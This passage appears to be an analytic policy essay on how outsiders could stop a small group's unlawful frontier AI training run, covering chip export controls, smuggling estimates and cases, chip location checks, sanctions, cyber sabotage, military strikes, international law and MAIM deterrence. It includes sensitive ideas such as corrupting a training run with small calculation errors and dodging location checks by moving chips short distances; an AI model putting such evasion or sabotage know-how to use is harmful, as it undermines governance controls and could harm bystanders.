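Pressure fails when a state cares more about the activity than about anything outsiders can take away. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Russia stopped allowing American inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and formally suspended its participation the next year, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The United States cancelled Russian inspectors' visas in response, but the inspections did not resume. Outsiders would have much more influence over a small country that depends on trade and has no strong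 reason to protect twenty foreigners.

Even the fastest success in the table, the arrests in Russia, took longer than the group's 130-day run. Stopping one small group after it has started training in an unwilling state can therefore fairly be called "nearly impossible". But that is much too pessimistic about changing a country's laws beforehand so that the group has fewer places to go.

Outsiders can arrange permission in advance with a state that is unable to act. In 2008 Somalia's transitional government, which controlled little of the country, agreed to let foreign navies pursue pirates in its waters, and the Security Council authorised them to do so. Somali pirates attacked 237 ships in 2011 and 15 in 2013, according to the International Maritime Bureau. Armed guards on merchant ships probably contributed as much to this decline as the navies did. A similar agreement on AI could let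 foreign inspectors join a search within days of a tip, instead of waiting months for a reply to a formal request. The inspectors would still need the tip and enough security on the ground to reach the building.

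## Can outsiders stop unlawful development by withholding chips?

Supply denial, which means withholding chips and the machines that make them, is the main tool outsiders can use without the host government's consent. A foreign inspector needs that government's permission to enter a building, but a chip maker can refuse an order without it. Supply denial also takes effect before training begins, so outsiders don't have to find and raid a hidden site. Its success depends on how many chips a developer can still get and how many it needs.

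Withholding chips is effective because buyers have few alternatives. TSMC makes most advanced chips using ASML's lithography machines, and Nvidia designs most AI chips. A country that wanted to supply itself would have to replace all three companies, as well as the specialised memory that comes almost entirely from two South Korean firms and one American one. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China. The United States goes further and claims authority over chips made abroad if American technology or software was used to make them. It can enforce this rule in Taiwan without sending police there, because a factory that defied it could lose the American tools it depends on.

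Companies can also act quickly. In November 2026 Nvidia told Dell, Super Micro and other partners to suspend deliveries of servers with its advanced chips to several countries, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026). The suspension didn't require the agreement of any government in the region, but it presumably stopped many lawful orders too.

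### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC delivers chips to Nvidia, which sells them to server makers. The server makers typically put eight chips in each server and sell the servers to cloud companies, or to distributors who resell them. The early stages involve a few large firms that keep good records and have a lot to lose. Outsiders usually lose track of a chip after a server maker ships it to a middleman, because they then rely on the buyer's word about who will use it and where.

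Sellers check some buyers. A Chinese broker told reporters that one $120 million order, for about 2,400 chips, was so large that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation. An order a tenth that size might not lead to an inspection. Inspections can also be inconclusive. By November 2025 Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's staff had counted only about 86,000 at its sites, according to Bloomberg. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or there may be an innocent explanation.

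The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the American controls with fewer than 600 employees. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before. In 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The servers in one alleged smuggling scheme cost more than ten times the bureau's annual budget. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) also notes this mismatch. The bureau therefore relies heavily on sellers to check their own customers. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) describes stricter checks after the smuggling investigations, but US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*).

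### How many chips reached China

The largest test of withholding chips began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is roughly a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's.

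Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China. Isabel Juniewicz, who wrote the report, estimated each of these flows separately and combined the results. For the first, she added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations may be false, and a lot of smuggling never comes to light. In simplified form, the total is

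$$S \approx \frac{r\,A}{d},$$

where *A* is the alleged quantity, *r* is the share of it that really reached China, and *d* is the share of all smuggling that somebody detects. Juniewicz puts *d* at about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but she considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If *r* is one half (my simplification would be too crude for a court, but it shows the effect), a detection rate of 80% gives 176,000 chips, 25% gives 564,000 and 10% gives 1.4 million.

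The full simulation, which treats each case separately, gives 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which is hard to estimate because no one can count undetected smuggling.

For the second flow, Juniewicz multiplied the number of dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 chips.

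The estimate rests mostly on the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which account for almost 90% of the alleged quantity. Neither had produced a conviction when the report came out in April 2026. Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), whose method Juniewicz partly borrowed, put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the value per unit in the Super Micro case. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is large.

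Export controls can slow a rival state even when some chips are smuggled past them, so the smuggling doesn't mean the controls failed against China. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price, and Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more chips if they could have ordered them freely.

### What courts have and have not established

The best-documented case comes from Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Within about seven months, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. Prosecutors also charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, but those charges are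 only allegations.

The Wire China reports that on the day the department announced the case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Withholding chips depends on the supplier's government still wanting to withhold them, and here the government relaxed its policy on the same chip it was prosecuting people for smuggling.

The Super Micro case is much larger, and most of it remains unproven. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises a March 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at their direction, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. It also alleges that the men deceived Super Micro's auditors and tried to deceive the Commerce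 Department's inspectors.

One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant.

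The indictment does not name the buyer. Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and named Alibaba as one of the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba said it had no business ties with OBON and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. OBON's chief executive also denied involvement, according to Head Topics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China*.

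In a separate case, the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes three charges over servers worth more than $300 million. The alleged shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. If the allegations are true, the arrest came about two years after the last shipment. An investigation that slow can still break up a long-running smuggling business, but a group that needs chips for only four months would have finished long before the arrest.

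### Thirty servers in Kuala Lumpur

On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, according to Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. The shipment lacked the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025. The Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) puts the value at $12.2 million and reports that officials suspect a syndicate was behind five attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers. The investigation was still open when customs announced the seizure.

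Customs did not say which chips the servers contained. If each held eight H100s, the 240 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would deliver

$$240 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 9.6 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 120 days. That is nearly the same as the twenty people's 300 chips at 30%. The servers were worth about $407,000 each, well above the $250,000 that eight H100s cost at the price Scher and colleagues quote, so they may have held newer chips that would finish sooner.

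240 chips are too few to matter between the United States and China, but they are enough for a small group's entire project. The table starts from Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute and shows how much would remain if enforcement prevented most of the smuggling. By Epoch AI's figures, China also has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of compute that was legally imported or made domestically.

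| Smuggling prevented | H100-equivalents that still get through | Addition to China's other compute | Clusters of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 660,000 | 55% | 2,750 |
| 90% | 66,000 | 5.5% | 275 |
| 99% | 6,600 | 0.55% | 27 |
| 99.9% | 660 | 0.06% | 2 |

The outcome in the third row would be very good for a government trying to slow China, but a government trying to keep every private group below 10²⁴ FLOP would still have 27 possible clusters to worry about.

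### What a small buyer lacks

The last column overstates the danger, because smuggled chips go mostly to wealthy customers in a country that tolerates the trade. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so dealers there can advertise. A group hiding from its own government would have to find a dealer willing to risk prison, and that dealer might be an undercover officer.

Dealers in China sell chips in small quantities. One told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. But these buyers had little reason to fear the local police.

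Seizures also hurt a small buyer more. If customs officers intercept a share *i* of shipments and each chip costs *c*, the average cost of a chip that arrives is

$$\frac{c}{1-i}.$$

If officers intercept 80% of smuggled shipments, a buyer with a state's money can still get the chips by paying five times as much, but a group that can afford only one shipment has an 80% chance of losing everything. The real interception rate is unknown. It is probably well below the 25% detection rate that Epoch AI assumes, because investigators often discover a scheme only after the chips have arrived.

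However, a small group may not need a smuggler. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 the United States required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, or to companies based in China and other restricted countries, wherever those companies operate. A new rule then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In most of the other 150 or so countries, a local firm with no restricted owner can generally buy 240 chips without an American licence.

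Even the broadest chip controls Washington has adopted would have allowed such a purchase. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped imports by most countries at roughly 50,000 H100s each from 2025 to 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), but it exempted buyers of up to about 1,700 H100s a year. The government never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. To deny chips to small groups, supplier countries would have to require licenses for small sales nearly everywhere, which would create far more paperwork for universities and ordinary companies.

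### Checking where the chips are

Chips that reported their location would let outsiders track them after the first sale. Timing a chip's response to a signal is well suited to detecting diversion across a continent. Hong Kong is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Hong Kong cannot respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. Through optical fibre, where light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, the response takes at least 25 milliseconds. If a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur never responds faster than that, someone should check where it is.

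Outsiders would learn little from the same location check if a group bought its chips in Kuala Lumpur and moved them to an industrial unit 50 kilometres away, because the chips' responses would still arrive quickly enough. Location checks would help most against a group that had to move its hardware across a border, and even then outsiders would need the new host country's help to recover it.

These checks were not compulsory as of early December 2026, because Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act. Nvidia has developed optional location software, but it opposes built-in back doors and remote off switches, which it says hackers could exploit. In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in its chips, and the company denied having any. A mandatory check could therefore reduce Nvidia's sales even if the check reported only location.

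### Rented chips and chips already sold

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude these rentals because they were generally legal.

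Under a November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives.

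A cluster of 240 H100s scores 3.8 million, less than a third of the threshold. Even 750 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days at 40% utilisation. The restriction on renting applies only to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in a restricted country, so it would not affect a group of twenty Americans.

It does show how a supplier can influence the use of chips it has already sold. A data centre that starts serving restricted customers needs authorisation even for chips already installed, and operators that already serve such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect. Those that fail to get one risk losing future supplies. This is a serious threat to a cloud company, which has to keep buying newer chips to stay competitive, but it would not deter a group that never plans to buy more.

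The world already has a large stock of chips that nobody can withhold any more. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million, enough for more than 90,000 clusters of 240. Most are in large data centres, but companies will sell many second-hand as newer models arrive. Older chips can do the same work if a group has enough of them. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is about a third as fast as an H100, so a group would need about 760 A100s to replace 240 H100s.

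### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are of little use. It told the Associated Press in March 2026 that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board", because it provides no service or support for such systems (*3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). Its spokesman John Rizzo has also said that Nvidia tracks sales of older chips on secondary markets, and that data centres are so complex that smuggling chips for them is difficult and risky (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).

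Withholding replacement chips is more likely to stop a large data centre that has to run for years than a small cluster that has to run for four months. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training around 200 times in 54 days. At that rate, 240 chips would have six or seven such faults in 120 days. A competent group with a few spare chips could restart from a saved copy of the model and carry on, though it would still need people who could diagnose the faults without Nvidia's help.

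### Rival suppliers

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. The usual reasoning is that a ban gives Chinese chip makers a protected market, and they use the revenue to fund better chips, until American companies have lost their customers and their leverage. China's government also insists that the controls have strengthened its industry.

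This argument is probably partly right. A Chinese company that cannot rely on American supplies has good reason to buy from Huawei even if Huawei's chips are worse. But China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before 2022, and the restrictions on lithography machines and memory make it harder to produce enough chips to meet demand. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's production has grown since then, but Chinese buyers still paid up to double for smuggled Nvidia chips in 2025, which suggests that domestic chips were worse, scarcer or both.

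The quality of Chinese chips matters less to small groups than whether China would sell to them. If the United States and China both refused to sell, as the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would require, the ban could cover nearly the whole market. If China stayed outside the treaty and exported freely, a group that Nvidia's dealers had turned away could buy from Huawei's dealers. Huawei's 910B is roughly a third as fast as an H100, so 240 of them would need about a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of the four months that 240 H100s would need.

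## Can sanctions, sabotage or force do what a local government will not?

Once a group has its chips, foreign governments have little left to withhold. If the host government won't act, foreign governments can punish the group or its host, sabotage the computers, or attack with soldiers or missiles. The harsher steps mostly require more precise information and are more likely to start a war.

| Step | What outsiders must know | Effect on a large data centre | Effect on twenty people with 300 chips | How it can escalate |
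|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the group | Names, companies, accounts | Loses suppliers, loans and customers | Slight during a four-month run | Rarely does |
| Sanctions on the host | The country, with convincing evidence | May close if the host needs trade | None unless the host can find them | Trade war |
| Cyber sabotage | The equipment and a way in | Delay, possibly damage | Slight if they work offline | Counter-attacks, harm to bystanders |
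| Raid | The building and its guards | Needs a large force | Could end the project | Battle with the host's forces |
| Air strike | The building | Can wreck it | Destroys the chips, perhaps the neighbours too | War |

### Punishing the group or its host

Financial sanctions freeze people's accounts abroad and forbid companies to deal with them. Sanctions would badly damage a data centre with 43,000 chips, which needs loans, spare parts and paying customers for years. But the twenty people have already spent their $9 million. Their largest remaining bill may be for electricity. Using 0.4 megawatts for 130 days at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $125,000, which they could pay in cash. Outsiders would also have to learn their names and act within four months, whereas American sanctions on the Khan network took years.

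Outsiders can impose sanctions knowing only which country is the host, but they need evidence to persuade other governments to join in. Researchers disagree widely about how often sanctions work. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues at the Peterson Institute studied 204 cases and judged about a third of them at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had reviewed an earlier version of their list and accepted only 5 of its 40 successes. He thought that in many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target had never really given in.

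### Stuxnet

Cyber sabotage can do physical damage without sending soldiers abroad. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to slow Iran's uranium enrichment. The control systems at the Natanz enrichment plant had no internet connection, so the worm probably came in on a portable drive. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

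Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the beginning of 2010. Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost nothing to about two years, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm also infected around 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, before a security firm in Belarus discovered it. American officials later blamed Iran for attacks on American banks' websites and for wiping some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012. Retaliation for Stuxnet is a plausible motive for both, though Iran was also angry about sanctions.

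Saboteurs who wiped a training cluster's disks might set its owners back only a day, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. Introducing small errors into the calculations would be more effective, so that the model learns badly and the developers blame their own methods. At a large company, spies could do this by recruiting an employee or tampering with a software update, but the twenty people could download what they need, disconnect the cluster and let nobody else in. Stuxnet reached computers that were also disconnected from the internet, but its makers had years to prepare and knew which plant they wanted to hit and what equipment it used.

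### Finding the right building

A raid comes closest to what the local police would do, because it can seize the chips and disks and capture the people. In May 2011 American special forces flew into Abbottabad, Pakistan, without the country's permission and killed Osama bin Laden. The CIA had traced one of his couriers to the house about nine months earlier, roughly twice as long as the group's whole training run would last, and officials still disagreed about whether bin Laden was there. Pakistan sent up fighter jets too late to catch the helicopters, but the two nominal allies had come close to a battle.

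The United States had far less information when it fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, Sudan, on 20 August 1998. Two weeks earlier, al-Qaeda had killed 224 people by bombing the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The Clinton administration said the factory had links to bin Laden and to the production of VX nerve agent. Its main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected nearby, in which the CIA found a chemical used to make VX.

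Al-Shifa made medicines, by some estimates half of Sudan's supply. American officials did not know that Salah Idris, a businessman, had bought the factory some months before the strike. A chemist hired by his lawyers tested samples from the site and found no trace of the chemical. In 1999 the US government released Idris's frozen assets instead of defending the freeze in court, but several former officials still defended the strike. No independent body investigated the evidence. The missiles killed one person at the factory, and the loss of medicines probably killed others, though nobody has a reliable count. When the owners sued for compensation, an American appeals court dismissed the case as a political question that judges could not decide.

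The missiles did not noticeably delay al-Qaeda either. The United States fired others at the group's camps in Afghanistan on the same day, but they missed bin Laden, and al-Qaeda carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 three years later.

An industrial unit with 38 servers inside would leave even less evidence than a chemical plant, because training a model leaves no residue in the soil to test. If a government were 90% sure that each of ten such buildings was a legitimate target and struck them all, it would have a 65% chance of hitting at least one that belonged to an innocent owner, assuming its errors were independent.

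### Osirak and Iran

Israel knew exactly where the Osirak nuclear reactor was, near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before Iraq had fuelled it, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate at the time.

The reactor never ran, but historians dispute whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. Defenders of the attack argue that Saddam Hussein might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. But French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching the reactor, which was poorly suited to making plutonium in secret. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack turned a hesitant programme into a determined and hidden one. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist in the programme whose other claims experts have often doubted, said that its staff grew from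 400 to 7,000. Inspectors discovered this programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, a four-day American and British bombing campaign against Iraq in December 1998, as a precedent for enforcing an AI agreement. The campaign was a response to Iraq's obstruction of inspectors, but it ended their access to the country. They left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

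Something similar has happened in Iran. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three active enrichment plants known to inspectors, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). Before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched a little further. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, thought in March 2026 that much of it had survived, including more than 200 kilograms in tunnels at Isfahan.

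Inspectors used to visit Iranian facilities almost daily, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since the attack. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify where the uranium was, and the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring as long as the United States threatens to attack. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, describes a further enrichment plant at Isfahan that nobody has inspected. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due the next day, but the bombing began before they could visit.

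The strikes did delay enrichment. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that in October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. But by then the United States and Israel had started a second war, in February 2026, and had given the nuclear programme as one of their reasons, even though President Trump had said the first strikes "obliterated" it. Grossi has warned that the fighting may convince some factions in Iran's government that the country needs a bomb.

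Enriching uranium to 60% is most of the work of making it suitable for a weapon, and that work is not lost if the uranium survives an attack on the centrifuges. A partly trained model can likewise survive the loss of its chips if someone keeps a copy elsewhere, and a few portable drives could hold a model the size of Trinity Large. If a missile destroyed the group's cluster on day 100, the surviving members would need new chips but only another month of training.

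Iran has also shown that data centres are easy to hit. On 1 March 2026, during the second war, its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain, Amazon told Fortune (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes these as the first physical attacks on public cloud infrastructure. It considers Iran highly unlikely to have known whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using the buildings, because cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where their work runs. The strikes interrupted banking and payments, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, which a customer with a forbidden training run could also do.

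### What the law allows

A state may usually choose whom it trades with, so most sanctions are lawful. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The two main exceptions in the Charter are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". A host government can also invite foreign forces in.

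Cyber sabotage can count as force if it does enough damage. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that its legal experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed on whether it was an armed attack.

Many governments accept that a state may act just before an attack begins. The classic test comes from an 1837 case in which British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Israel claimed self-defence after Osirak, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Grossi has made a similar argument about Iran, telling the IAEA's board that armed attacks on peaceful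 nuclear facilities violate the Charter, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

Some governments say that a state attacked by a private group may strike the group on foreign soil if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent. Britain, Turkey and Australia have made similar arguments. Critics, including Mexico and Brazil, fear that strong states will use the doctrine to justify attacking weak ones. In 2005 the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim that it had acted in self-defence in the Congo, because the Congolese state was not responsible for the rebels' attacks. The court did not decide whether a large enough attack by a private group could justify force by itself.

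Even governments that accept the doctrine would have trouble applying it to AI training. It concerns where a state may defend itself, and it applies only if someone has attacked that state or is about to. A training run injures nobody while it lasts. The finished model may be harmless, and if it is dangerous, its owners may never use it against the state that feels threatened. The owners may also be breaking no local law, in which case the host government is not refusing to stop a crime.

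The best legal argument for striking anyway relies on a broader idea of imminence. Some lawyers and governments think a threat is imminent when the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent the harm. If nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, that last chance would come during training, even if the harm were months away. The argument is serious for anyone who shares this fear, but it would let any state attack based on its own forecast about a technology, and governments disagree far more about this forecast than about what a nuclear bomb can do.

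The UN Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace before any attack. Doing so requires nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. A treaty led by the United States and China would already have the support of two of these five.

### Treaty measures against countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues include most of these steps in Article XII of their proposed agreement, which calls them "Protective Actions". A member may take them if it has credible evidence that any state or other actor is working towards superintelligence, whether or not the host state has joined. The member should normally start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but it can skip these in an emergency. The stronger measures are sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing the chips and destroying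 them by military force.

The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or change a government. The attacker must publicly name its targets and explain what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate. Since the agreement presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, the twenty people could become a target after little more than a day of training.

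*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, contains a nearly identical article. The main difference is who reviews the attack. In Scher and colleagues' version, the reviewing council at first has only two members, the United States and China, so it could probably not condemn either of them. Under Article XII of the *Tentative Draft*, a council of fifteen reviews each action and reports to all the treaty's members. It decides by majority, so it could condemn an American or Chinese strike.

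Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even war if the other country chose to escalate. It predicts that force would be rare, because leaders who understood the danger would not want to build a superintelligence and other leaders would not want to test a coalition of great powers. It cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but that precedent looks weaker after the second war and more than a year without inspections.

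Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, a member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable all its large clusters. A country that has left remains subject to Article XII. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as off switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. These rules mostly concern governments, and the twenty people could complete their run almost three times within the twelve-month notice period.

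The promise not to retaliate binds only the treaty's members. A country that never signed has not consented to being bombed, and where a treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter takes priority. Article XII therefore has the weakest legal basis against the countries most likely to be its targets. The book acknowledges that its authors are "not well-versed in international law" and asks experts to revise the draft treaty.

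Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty contains, and that explicit rules make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also warns that if the threat is not believable and members are unsure whether they can stop a project elsewhere, those with their own chips may drop the limits and race to finish first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

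Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states rely on sabotage, without a treaty banning development. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, so rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to build one before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

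The steps in MAIM escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as an insider spoiling a training run, and then to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. The next step is a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of something worse. They also propose building the largest data centres far from cities.

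One weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a missile launch is much easier to recognise than progress towards superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it is surging ahead. They could also miss a better algorithm, just as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised many officials in January 2025. If each government fears that the other is about to attack its data centres, both have a reason to strike first. Spies who watch a rival's project can also steal from it, which speeds up the race.

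It is also unclear where states' red lines on AI are, and how far an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will improve defences so much that covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

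In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that suitable measures could turn this impulse into more stable deterrence. They may well be right about how governments would behave, but this does not give governments a reliable way to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

### Groups that threats do not reach

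Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that MAIM needs "rational actors". It also needs actors that others can find. Let *G* be what a developer expects to gain from a finished model, *C* the cost of trying, *s* the chance that a coercer finds and stops the project in time, and *L* any further loss the coercer then inflicts. A developer that cares only about these amounts will go ahead if

$$(1-s)\,G > C + sL.$$

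For a state with 43,000 chips, *C* is about $1.3 billion for the chips alone. If rivals have a 90% chance of stopping the project, the state must expect success to bring more than $13 billion for the attempt to be worthwhile, even if rivals impose no other penalty. If they could also inflict $100 billion in trade or war damage, the gain would have to exceed $900 billion.

For the twenty people, *C* is $9 million. Suppose they value the finished model at $20 million and outsiders have a 2% chance of finding them, as the earlier assumptions imply. *L* would then have to exceed $530 million to deter them, far more than they own. They might fear for their lives, but soldiers and drug traffickers often accept a risk of death above 2%. A group that believes its model will save the world, or that wants to destroy the world, may put no limit on *G*.

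Outsiders can instead threaten the host government, which has more to lose than the group and a known location. This could persuade governments to turn away large developers, whose data centres would be obvious targets. Against a small group, such threats have the same limit as sanctions, because they work only if the government can find the group. Bombing a country whose government cannot do so would punish its inhabitants for something they cannot change.

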